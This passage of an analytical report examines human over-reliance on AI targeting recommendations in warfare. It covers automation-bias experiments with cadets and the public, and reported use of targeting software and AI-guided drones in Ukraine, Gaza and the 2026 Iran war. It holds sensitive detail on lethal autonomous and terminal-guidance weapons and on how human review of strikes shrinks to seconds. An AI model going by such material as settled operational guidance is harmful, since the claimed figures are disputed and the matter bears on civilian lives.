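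The model also had that enemy's exact positions. A real brigade would have some positions that were hours old and some that belonged to decoys, so a useful test would give the software false reports and count how many of its plans depended on them. Units near the front will also have less data and computing power. Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages the Army's data and AI projects, says in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) that computing is almost unlimited for AI at the strategic level but "an entirely different story" in a foxhole.

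DASH 3 put people under stress, but the published scores are for the plans they wrote themselves. If the software spreads, staff will mainly check its plans, often late at night and after several days with little sleep. An army could cheaply test how well tired staff do this during any long exercise. It would give the same drafts to one staff on its first morning and another on its fourth night, with faults planted in some of them, such as the use of an infrared weapon under cloud, and count the faults each staff missed.

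## Experiments and surveys on trust in machine recommendations

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) that people in a simulation of drone strikes usually changed their minds when a robot disagreed with them, even though the robot answered at random. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report that cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, resisted wrong advice much better in their test. Both experiments used short tasks on a screen, so they are better evidence of how people treat a machine's advice than of how often a tired staff would approve a wrong strike.

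### Errors of omission and commission

An error of commission means acting on a machine's wrong advice, as the fires officer would if she approved a strike on an obvious tractor labelled "howitzer". An error of omission means failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as she would if she ignored a real howitzer on her screen because the software hadn't marked it.

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used a simulated cockpit to test how an automated aid affected people's errors. Participants with a usually reliable aid missed 41% of the events that it failed to report, while participants without the aid missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that accurate instruments contradicted, participants followed it about 65% of the time.

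Omission errors are awkward to study because people must first get used to a machine that works. *The Development of Overtrust* (2021) used an imaginary pet-feeding robot. Participants imagined being on holiday with a cat at home, and could either call to check on the robot or go on a jungle trip. The robot fed the cat successfully several times and then failed. A military version of the experiment might use a network that finds every howitzer for a week and then misses one.

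To tell over-reliance from sensible trust, experimenters have to make some of the advice wrong and find out what people would have answered without it. Suppose an officer labels 100 vehicles alone and gets 70 right. If she then accepts all the advice of software that is right 90% of the time, she gets 90 right. Relying on the software is sensible even though she accepts ten mistakes, because she made 30 alone. She shows automation bias when she drops a correct answer for wrong advice, and algorithm aversion when she keeps a wrong answer despite good reason to believe the software.

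### Knowing a little about AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some of the features hidden. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

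Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, using a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. They interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On their account, complete novices distrust AI, beginners trust it too much and experts have learned its limits.

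These percentages count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the pattern is weaker evidence about automation bias than it first appears. The experts may have rejected good advice as well as bad. The sample also included few experts. Half the participants scored below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 got full marks on the quiz.

Other influences were small. After AI advice, people switched about 3.5 percentage points more often in the hard rounds than in the easy ones, and about one point less often for each practice round they had got right. They switched most often when the advice came from a human analyst with "extensive testing and training". When the adviser was still in training, though, they switched more often for an algorithm than for a person. This matters for armies that try out unfinished software, since people may be more forgiving of it than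 of an analyst who is still being trained.

### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets in May 2025. They had invited all 529 students on a compulsory international relations course and offered a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

The main comparison uses the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the easy rounds with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. But these rates include rounds in which the advice was right, about half the total, where this error was impossible. In the easy rounds with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4–12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0–21.3%), after adjusting for age,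 sex, practice scores and views of AI. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Cadets also responded more than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when it had extensive testing and 4.6% when it was still in training, while the public's rates hardly differed. (The study's summary tables give higher overall switching rates than its text, but in both the cadets switch a little over half as often as the public.) Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as good calibration. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but in this experiment it didn't help cadets judge accuracy, because well-tested advisers and those still in training were equally likely to be wrong. A label such as "98% correct", based on tests at a desert range, could mislead the officers who pay attention to such labels.

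The cadets were more likely than the public to find AI exciting, and also more likely to think it dangerous. The public tended to agree that AI is more accurate than humans, while the cadets tended to disagree.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Their own analysis gives some reason for doubt, because neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice once they controlled for group. If knowledge of AI had protected the cadets, better-informed people within each group should also have done better.

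The groups also differed in skill. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the young public 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. People who are guessing lose nothing by taking a machine's advice, so their switches to its answer aren't good evidence of automation bias. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill, and some of the gap may come from the cadets being better at the task or trying harder.

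### Was algorithm aversion really more common?

The reported rates of algorithm aversion, 44.4% of easy rounds with AI advice for cadets and 45.1% for the public, are far higher than those for automation bias, but they are probably much too high. They seem to include every round in which the advice was right and the participant kept the first answer, even when that answer was already correct. Kahn and colleagues say they looked at cases where the advice contradicted the participant, but their 516 cadet rounds are about as many as 236 cadets would produce if every easy round with AI advice counted.

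A rough correction is to exclude the rounds in which the machine merely agreed with a cadet's right answer. The advice should have been right in about 258 of the 516 rounds. If cadets were as accurate in those rounds as in practice, they had already given the right answer in about 200. They kept their first answer 229 times, which leaves about 30 real refusals out of nearly 60 chances to correct a mistake. The same calculation for the public gives about 300 refusals out of 380 chances.

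So the cadets may have refused about half of the useful corrections, and the public about four-fifths. Kahn and colleagues had predicted that cadets would be less averse to algorithms, and reported that the results contradicted this prediction. This estimate suggests the prediction may have been right. The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions, but the researchers could settle the matter by publishing the counts for rounds in which the adviser disagreed.

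Ignoring a machine that is right can have serious consequences. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the crew had rejected a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

### A robot's advice on whether to kill

In the first of two experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, 135 people saw a series of eight images, each shown for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

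Participants' first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58.3% of their identifications, and in 61.9% of cases they made the opposite firing decision to the one their first answer implied. Their accuracy in those rounds fell to 53.8%. If their first answers were also 72.1% accurate in those rounds, they reversed about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. This suggests they had some sense of when they were wrong, but not enough to keep their accuracy from falling.

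People who stood by their answer had rated their confidence in it at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who gave way to the robot. Those who gave way became no more confident, which suggests that they deferred without being convinced. People who rated the robot as more intelligent deferred more often. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen, and in the second experiment a more humanlike robot was only modestly more persuasive. Participants were more willing to drop an "enemy" answer than a "civilian" one, so they showed some reluctance to kill.

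Participants may have been acting reasonably. The robot said that it could make mistakes, but nobody told them it was answering at random, and they never learned which answers were right. It disagreed with them half the time, while a robot as accurate as they were would have disagreed about 40% of the time. Twelve rounds were too few to tell the two apart reliably. A fires officer who never finds out what her shells hit would have the same difficulty detecting a bad target-recognition program.

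### How much wrong advice people catch

The earlier calculations about human review depended on how many of the software's errors a reviewer catches. Neither paper reports this directly, but the published figures allow a rough estimate.

| Group | First answers correct | Correct answers reversed after wrong advice | Right final answers after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 77% | about 10% | about 69% |
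| Young public | 52% | about 35% | about 34% |
| Holbrook's participants | 72% | about 53% | about 34% |

The first-column figures for the cadets and the public come from untimed practice. If the cadets did worse when timed, their actual catch rate was below 69%. The tasks also differ too much to show that cadets would do better than Holbrook's participants on the same test.

In the farmland example, when the reviewer caught half of the false positives, 52% of the approved attacks were wrong. If the reviewer caught 69%, as the cadets did, about 40% would be wrong. At a catch rate of 34%, 58% would be wrong. These percentages aren't forecasts for any real network, because identifying aircraft silhouettes is different from identifying tractors in drone video. They do suggest that an army needs evidence for the example's more hopeful assumption, a 90% catch rate, before relying on it.

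### Moral advice

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command post. The cadets then faced a dilemma with no agreed right answer. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians.

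About 48% of the cadets changed their answer, and the rate was nearly the same with a robot adviser (20 of 41) as with a human one (10 of 21). When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 cadets changed their answer again, and 16 returned to their original answer.

This is evidence of influence but not of automation bias, because the questions had no correct answers. The experiment also had no group that answered again without advice, and some people change their minds simply because they are asked twice. The result still matters for proportionality, because no instrument can measure whether a commander has weighed civilian harm correctly. If many officers' judgements shift with the latest recommendation, whoever writes the software's recommendations influences how much weight those officers give to civilian lives.

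Cadets are also convenient to study, since an instructor can reach hundreds of them by email. But they are young, and Kahn and colleagues call for the same tests on non-commissioned officers and mid- to late-career officers. Twenty years of experience might make an officer quicker to spot a bad recommendation, or more used to trusting the equipment.

### What reduces over-reliance

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's is a popular remedy. It makes them look at the evidence themselves and leaves a record of what they thought. But Holbrook's participants did this in every round and still dropped about half of their correct answers. They might have done worse if the robot had answered first, but the experiment didn't test that.

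In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of forcing people to think about a machine's advice in a civilian task, including making them decide first or wait for the advice. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations than when the machine simply gave its advice with an explanation, but they liked the most effective designs least. This is a practical problem for an army, because staff under pressure tend to find ways around software that slows them down.

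Explaining a machine's recommendations has had mixed results. In a review cited by Kahn and colleagues, Romeo and Conti found that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. If the software explains that it chose "howitzer" because of a long barrel, the officer may mistake a pipe for a barrel. Romeo and Conti favour designs that make people check the advice against independent evidence, such as the radar record of gunfire in the farm strike.

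Warning people that the machine was unproven nearly halved switching among the cadets but barely affected the young public. Such a warning also discourages people from taking good advice along with bad. A confidence score for each recommendation could in principle be more useful, because an officer could spend her time on the doubtful ones. This would work only if recommendations scored at 70% are right 70% of the time.

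Training has the most official support, and nearly 60 countries have endorsed a declaration that explicitly recommends it as a way to reduce automation bias. The West Point results are encouraging but can't show how much training helps, because participants weren't randomly assigned to it. A military academy could measure the effect by giving a randomly chosen half of a class a course on how software fails, then testing everyone with planted errors.

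Better software can make people less careful. A review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better software can still reduce the number of errors that get through. Suppose a program makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations and its users catch 70, so 30 get through. If a better version makes only 10 errors and its less watchful users catch three, seven get through. But the human check now contributes very little, so an army can't count on it to catch rare, serious errors.

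These remedies will not help much if the procedure is to trust the machine. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice favoured the automatic settings on the Patriot air-defence system before its fatal accidents in 2003. An operator who follows such a procedure may have no personal bias towards the machine.

### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer can catch errors only while she can still do the task herself. The evidence on whether people lose this ability mostly covers months, not years, and comes from outside the armed forces. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found growths that can turn cancerous 28.4% of the time in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% of the time in the three months after. The doctors may have come to depend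 on the software, although other changes at the clinics could have contributed.

People can also learn a machine's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), participants sorted items with help from an AI that made a consistent error. They kept making the same error after the researchers removed the AI, and it didn't fade as they continued sorting. It also spread to ambiguous items, which suggests they had learned a wrong rule and weren't just out of practice.

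This would be a particular problem for armies that use experienced operators to check the software. An officer who has spent a year looking at vehicles with the program's labels may have learned to see howitzers wherever the program labels them. Her agreement would then be weak evidence that a label is correct. An army could keep some reviewers who work without the labels and compare their error rates with hers every few months.

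### What the public accepts

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Ipsos ran the survey online between late January and early March 2026. The table gives average answers in five of the countries, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the last column, a higher number means stronger agreement.

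| Country | Analyse satellite images | Identify air-strike targets | Suggest attacks during combat | Destroy enemy units without human intervention | "Machines should never decide on life and death without human control" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 5.08 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| USA | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
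| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |

The fully autonomous system was the least popular use in all nine countries, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the UK. The last two columns are hard to reconcile, because people strongly agreed that machines should never decide on life and death alone but gave a middling rating to a machine that does. The wording may partly explain this, since the question described a defence system attacking enemy units on a battlefield. Respondents would probably have given lower ratings to a drone hunting suspects in a town.

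General views of AI predicted support better than moral objections did. Respondents who thought AI would benefit society were much more favourable to its military use, and those who accepted military force were somewhat more favourable. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to overall support, but it clearly lowered ratings of the fully autonomous system. Many people had no opinion, and in France about a third of respondents did not rate the autonomous system.

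The public was fairly comfortable with software that suggests attacks during combat, which Jungherr and colleagues class as keeping a human in the loop. Respondents presumably imagined a person making their own judgment. The researchers didn't ask how respondents would feel if that person had half a minute to decide and usually agreed with the machine.

### What officers say they trust

Surveys of the US armed forces suggest cautious approval. Kahn and colleagues summarise work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which some of the cadets and other military respondents trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". Similarly, the West Point cadets liked AI but doubted that it was more accurate than people.

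However, people's stated trust in AI may not reliably predict how they act on its advice. In the West Point analysis, general trust in AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice. Holbrook and colleagues did find a link, but they asked about trust in the particular robot people had just worked with. An army that wants to know whether its officers rely too much on a targeting program would therefore learn more by planting errors in the program's recommendations than by giving officers a questionnaire.

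### From the desk to the battlefield

These experiments could exaggerate over-reliance in some ways. Participants did an unfamiliar task for little or no reward, with no colleague to ask and no other sensor to check. A fires officer knows her equipment, can sometimes send the drone back for another look and may face an investigation if she kills a civilian, so she has more reason to question a machine's recommendation and more ways to check it.

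In other ways the real danger is probably greater. The advice in both experiments was wrong about half the time, while a useful targeting program would be right far more often, which would make people more complacent. Participants looked at one picture at a time, while an officer must also attend to radios, maps and a queue of other targets. She may also be exhausted and frightened. If she thinks the howitzers are about to shell her own troops, waiting will seem dangerous too.

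Desk experiments are most likely to miss errors of omission. The West Point design could not measure them because participants could answer a second time only after receiving advice. The test also took a median of 12 minutes, which is hardly long enough for participants' attention to lapse.

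## Engagement networks and targeting aids in war

Ukraine, Israel and the United States have used software to find or select targets in recent wars, but almost every published figure for how well it works comes from an army, a manufacturer or an unnamed officer. The accounts from Ukraine are the most detailed and the most relevant to ground forces. Israeli intelligence officers described approving a machine's recommendations in seconds during the war in Gaza, which the Israeli army disputes. Published accounts of the American campaign against Iran in 2026 give large strike counts but little information about what the software contributed.

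### How Delta passes on a sighting

Delta is a shared digital map that Ukraine's forces use on phones, tablets and computers. Volunteers created it after 2014 because reports from their reconnaissance drones reached the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone before the guns were ready. In August 2025 the defence minister ordered every level of the armed forces to use it, according to Janes. Gun crews also have separate programs such as Kropyva, a tablet app that calculates firing data.

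James Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor who spent six months with the American group that assists Ukraine's forces, describes the process for the Modern War Institute. An operator might watch thirty drone feeds at once, while recognition software called Avengers searches many more, mainly for vehicles and military equipment. When the software flags something, a person checks the video and labels the object only as precisely as the picture allows, for example as a howitzer, a car or an unknown. The person then posts it to the map with its coordinates, the time, an image and a username. Nearby gun and drone crews see it at once, and the local commander can attack without asking a higher headquarters.

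In the farm strike, this would let the fires officer open the picture behind the label and message the drone crew to ask what they saw. She would have much better grounds for refusing than an officer who sees only a label and a score. But if the first person makes a mistake, it is passed on to everyone who opens the map. Andreasen warns that an old coordinate or a weak identification can send a drone to the wrong place even when the drone works perfectly. He wants the US Army to license Delta, so he is an advocate as well as a witness. He doesn't say how long reviewers usually take.

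For *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon*, Méheut and Konovalova (2026) watched part of this process in an underground command post. A red frame appeared on a screen around a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer logged the soldier's coordinates, and within minutes three attack drones were in the air. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to two other units. The reporters' account is independent, but it covers only what they could see in a post that the army let them visit.

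A battalion chief of staff told the same reporters that artillery once needed at least 20 minutes to fire its first rounds after a unit reported an enemy position, and now needs three to five. This is one officer's estimate, without logs to support it. An NV headline, *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes*, soon applied the figure to drones instead of artillery. Some Russian crews are reportedly as fast without such a network, so the software may not explain the whole improvement.

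The defence ministry claims that Avengers identifies 70% of the enemy vehicles and equipment visible in the video it processes, taking about 2.2 seconds for each. Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* calls this "70% accuracy", which could instead mean that 70% of the software's flags are correct and reviewers have to reject the rest. Neither version includes a count of false positives. The 70% figure is well below the 98–99% that General Murray claimed for the US Army's tests, and camouflage and poor video may account for some of the difference.

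People also still seem to find most of what appears on the map. The state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media credits the automatic search with helping to detect thousands of potential targets a month. Troops add more than 8 million objects to Delta each month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*.

### Two million recorded hits

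Ukraine's drones hit about 105,800 targets in January 2026 and 257,264 in October, according to ministry figures in UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck* (2026). The total from January to 17 November was about 2 million. October's figure averages 8,300 hits a day, but it isn't comparable with NATO's goal of 1,500 targets because Ukraine's count covers the whole front and includes individual soldiers, shelters and enemy drones shot down.

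Specialists at Brave1, the government's defence-technology cluster, verify the records. The count is therefore more reliable than a commander's impression, but Brave1 is part of the war effort, and outsiders can't repeat the check. The records are also used to award units points for confirmed hits, which gives crews much more reason to log strikes on enemy vehicles than mistaken strikes on civilian ones. The ministry's published categories don't include wrong targets.

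Some of the growth may come from better record-keeping, because a new part of Delta replaced paper reports on drone missions in early 2026. It is also hard to tell how much of the fighting drones do. Censor.NET's *At this stage of war, drones account for about 60%* reports a figure that Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, gave in late 2025. Ten months later, a former defence minister put the share of strikes at over 95%. Drone use grew in between, but the two men may also have been counting different things.

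None of these totals gives a hit rate. Syrskyi reported 304,000 drone missions and about 81,500 targets hit in one month, or about 27 targets hit per 100 missions, but many of those missions were presumably reconnaissance flights. The figures also don't separate drones that used AI from drones that didn't.

### The last 500 metres

Many Ukrainian attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. Jamming or a hill often cuts the link to the pilot shortly before impact. A terminal-guidance module is meant to complete the attack without that link. After the pilot finds a target and locks on to it, the software tracks the target from one video frame to the next and steers the drone into it.

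One such module, TFL-1, works over the final 400–500 metres and costs $50–100, according to a *Le Monde* report cited in Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*. A drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 500 metres in 25 seconds. If the link is down for that time, nobody can call off the attack, even if another drone shows that the target is an ambulance. Because the pilot has still chosen the target, this would be a semi-autonomous weapon under the US policy described earlier.

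Use of these modules has grown from a low base. In Breaking Defense (2025), Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that AI-guided drones made up about 0.5% of Ukraine's purchases and that the military wanted to raise that share to at least half in 2025. In 2026 the ministry announced that successful AI-guided strikes had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it gave no starting number, so the actual number of strikes is unknown.

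The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* also describes a trial of modules from seven companies. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Passing required two hits in three attempts, and six companies passed. This is a fairly easy standard, since a module that hits only half the time would have a 50% chance of passing. The trial did not test whether a drone could avoid attacking the wrong vehicle.

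Hit rates in combat vary widely. The figures below come from GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, Velhan, Ukrainska Pravda's *Every third sortie results in a hit* (2026) and Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*.

| Drones | Claimed hits | Who made the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot-flown drones, 2024 | 30–50% | An unnamed Ukrainian official |
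| TFL-1 in tests | 10 of 10 | Test data, as relayed by *Le Monde* |
| TFL-1 in combat, 2025 | About half of 20 | A pilot in Ukraine's Nemesis brigade |
| Mid-range drones, 2026 | A third of sorties | The same brigade |
| Hornet, a mid-range drone | Above 80% | A Russian Telegram channel |

The two TFL-1 results show how much a module's performance can drop between a test and a battle. Twenty strikes is also a small sample. A module with a true hit rate anywhere from about 27% to 73% could plausibly produce that result, and the whole range for pilot-flown drones falls within those limits. The manufacturer claims two to four times as many successful missions, according to razomua.media's *FPV at the price of a smartphone*. The Hornet figure is the oddest, because a Russian analyst can study wreckage but has no obvious way of knowing how many drones Ukraine launched.

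Andreasen found that experienced pilots often prefer to fly the last stretch themselves because they hit more often than the software does. They can adjust the aim point and notice when the tracker has locked onto the wrong object. A pilot quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine drones AI swarms* called the technology "raw" and said it struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. The modules are still useful when the link is failing, because a drone that hits half the time is much better than one that crashes. If pilots switch them on mainly in those cases, the modules are being used for the hardest attacks.

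### Drones sent to search an area

The Hornet appears to rely more on automation. It can fly more than 200 kilometres, and an unnamed defence source told Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of them in the three months to September 2026, most with AI guidance. Ukraine's AI-equipped long-range drones navigate without satellite signals by comparing the roads and rivers below with stored images, according to the ministry's account in Euromaidan Press (2026).

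Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area over 100 miles away and use AI to direct them onto Russian military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). If nobody confirms each target, Hornets used this way are autonomous weapons under the US definition.

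The ministry says a human always makes the decision to strike, and the French think tank Ifri also found that operators keep control of lethal decisions. Both statements could be consistent with Brown's description if an operator approves each target over a video link, or if "the decision to strike" means the decision to launch. In the second case, an operator would send the drone to a stretch of road, where it would select a truck on its own. The published descriptions don't establish which practice is usual, and video of an explosion wouldn't show how the target was chosen.

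Drones with terminal guidance may need little new equipment to search for targets autonomously. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian companies build software that fits many kinds of drone. DroneXL (2026) reports that the maker of TFL-1 plans to progress from terminal guidance to autonomous search and attack.

### Russia's versions and the "Army of Robots"

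Russia has similar weapons. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone, in May 2025, and say it strikes by itself after an operator has chosen the target. Rob Lee, an analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, told the BBC that Russia now also uses AI-equipped drones against the cities of Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv, as reported in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). He said the drones still make many errors in recognizing targets, but gave no rate. Such errors are far more likely to hit civilians in a city than near the trenches.

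Russia also used a simpler way to avoid jamming, controlling drones through a long fibre-optic cable. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a Ukrainian AI executive, told Euromaidan Press that this worked far better than AI targeting. The cable also lets the pilot watch the target until impact, which keeps more of the attack under human control than AI targeting does.

The "Army of Robots" is still a plan. Mykhailo Fedorov, whom President Zelenskyy dismissed as Ukraine's defence minister in July 2026, launched it on 26 September as a private initiative to fund, build and test battlefield robots. He modelled it on the Army of Drones, which he started in 2022. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, is the lead investor in a related fund, according to Tech.eu's *Make robots fight instead of people* (2026). The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches 'Army of Robots' initiative* reports that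 Fedorov wants a humanoid robot to kill an enemy soldier within six months and an assault without infantry to take a position within twelve. People still have to occupy the ground after even the best-known robot assaults, and most ground robots carry supplies.

The initiative describes human control inconsistently. It calls for "full autonomy" on its website, but the narrator of its launch video says people control the systems from a safe distance, according to NDTV's *In 'Avengers: Age Of Ultron' Moment* (2026).

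### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli army used two main targeting aids in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings to attack. It compares surveillance data with data on earlier targets and sends its suggestions to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. According to intelligence officers, Lavender lists people it links to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

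Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli army until 2023, said that his targeting division had used such software to produce 100 targets a day during the war of May 2021, compared with 50 a year in Gaza before. A lower standard for what counts as a target would also produce many more targets, with or without AI, and may explain part of the increase, at least in the later war. A former targeting official told the *Guardian* that the army had not previously bombed the homes of junior Hamas members but now seemed to bomb members' homes regardless of rank.

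The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank sympathetic to Israel, found a flaw in the Gospel after the 2021 war. The system had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because analysts had thrown away the cases they rejected. A program trained on such data gets many examples of howitzers and few of tractors, so it has little chance to learn the difference. The institute hoped the army had since fixed this.

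The main account of Lavender is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham. Six intelligence officers who had served in the war told him that the army relied on the program almost completely in the first weeks and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said officers didn't have to examine the underlying intelligence. In the extract in Longreads (2024), one said he and his colleagues typically spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. The officers said the army knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. A related system, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a marked man came home, often to his family, according to The Conversation.

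At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours. At an hour each, it would take 37,000 hours, or about a month for 100 analysts working 12-hour days. The army could therefore probably have done a fuller review, but it would have been much slower. Checking that a target was male would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not a male relative, neighbour or police officer. If the officers' account is right, a wrong recommendation would usually have gone through, and by that rough test the software was determining who was a target.

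The 10% figure reportedly comes from a check on a sample of names, after which the army approved the program for wide use. If the rate applied to the whole list, 3,700 people were on it by mistake. That estimate is uncertain because nobody has published the sample or what the checkers counted as an error. If they used the same intelligence as the software, they would have missed some of its mistakes. The figure also leaves out everyone killed beside a correctly identified target. The officers said that the army allowed strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill 5 to 20 civilians, which the army denies.

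Besides disputing the numbers, the army said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that the "system" in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its directives require analysts to independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. Both sides could be right about procedure, since a rule may require an independent examination that officers under pressure complete in 20 seconds, but they contradict each other about what Lavender does. Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army didn't deny that Lavender exists.

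Independent analysts have not been able to settle the matter. The *Guardian* published the same officers' accounts, which +972 had shared with it, so its report isn't a separate confirmation. The American broadcaster NPR wrote in December 2023 that no outsider knew how many of the Gospel's targets the army had attacked. Outsiders can photograph a destroyed building and count the dead, but that doesn't show whether a program had listed the building as a target.

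Some other Israeli systems are better documented. In 2026 the newspaper *Haaretz* obtained internal army papers on Server in the Sky, software that runs on surveillance and strike drones. It detects and classifies targets, works out whether a command centre or ground unit needs to know about them, and hands tracking from one drone to another. These functions make it closer to a ground engagement network than Lavender is. The papers are good evidence of what the army designed the software to do, but they don't show how often it was wrong.

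Identifying a target correctly doesn't prevent heavy civilian losses. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that an AI tool for analysing phone calls had helped locate Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. The strikes that followed killed him and more than 125 civilians.

### Maven in the war with Iran

Bloomberg reported that the United States used the Maven Smart System to hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran and 5,000 within ten days. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets hit after 38 days. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, confirmed in March that it used "advanced AI tools" and said that people made the final decisions on targets.

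These numbers mostly measure how fast aircraft and missiles can strike, though people often cite them as evidence of how fast AI makes targeting. The average fell from 1,000 targets on the first day to about 290 a day after the tenth. Many of the targets were air-defence sites, command posts and factories, which planners can study for months before a war. The strike rate therefore doesn't show whether planners reviewed the targets carefully the year before or hastily that morning.

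Maven included Anthropic's language model, Claude, and AFP reported in June that a legal briefing showed xAI's Grok had helped guide strikes. After Anthropic refused to support autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the Pentagon brought in other companies, including OpenAI, to replace it. Press accounts mention intelligence work, targeting and damage assessment, but not what a model wrote about any particular target or how an officer checked it. Given Drinkall's results, the change of supplier was a reason to test the system again.

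According to CNN's unnamed sources, US special operations command produced an intelligence report the same spring, written partly with AI, which wrongly claimed that a Chinese ship was carrying materials for a nuclear weapons programme. Several people accepted the report, and aircraft were already in the air for an operation to stop the ship when further checks showed that it was wrong. Investigators are also looking into whether AI played a part in the strike on a school in Minab.

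### From air campaigns to a brigade

The evidence from Gaza and Iran applies only partly to ground forces. Air planners can plan a strike on a fixed building from a headquarters far from the fighting, with good communications and often days to prepare. The fires officer has to deal with moving targets, her own troops nearby and enemy jamming of her communications. Strike totals from Iran are therefore almost no help in estimating how many howitzers her brigade could safely attack in a day.

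The reported behaviour of reviewers is more likely to carry over to a brigade in combat. The officers in Gaza worked in offices, and by their account commanders still pressed them for more targets until each review took seconds. A brigade under shellfire would have more reason to rush its reviews.

Ukraine's experience is much closer to a brigade's, but most civilians near the front have left, and nearly every vehicle there belongs to one army or the other. These conditions resemble the enemy assembly area in the earlier calculations, so even a good record in Ukraine would be weak evidence of how well these systems would work in inhabited farmland.

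### What the machine decided, and what the person saw

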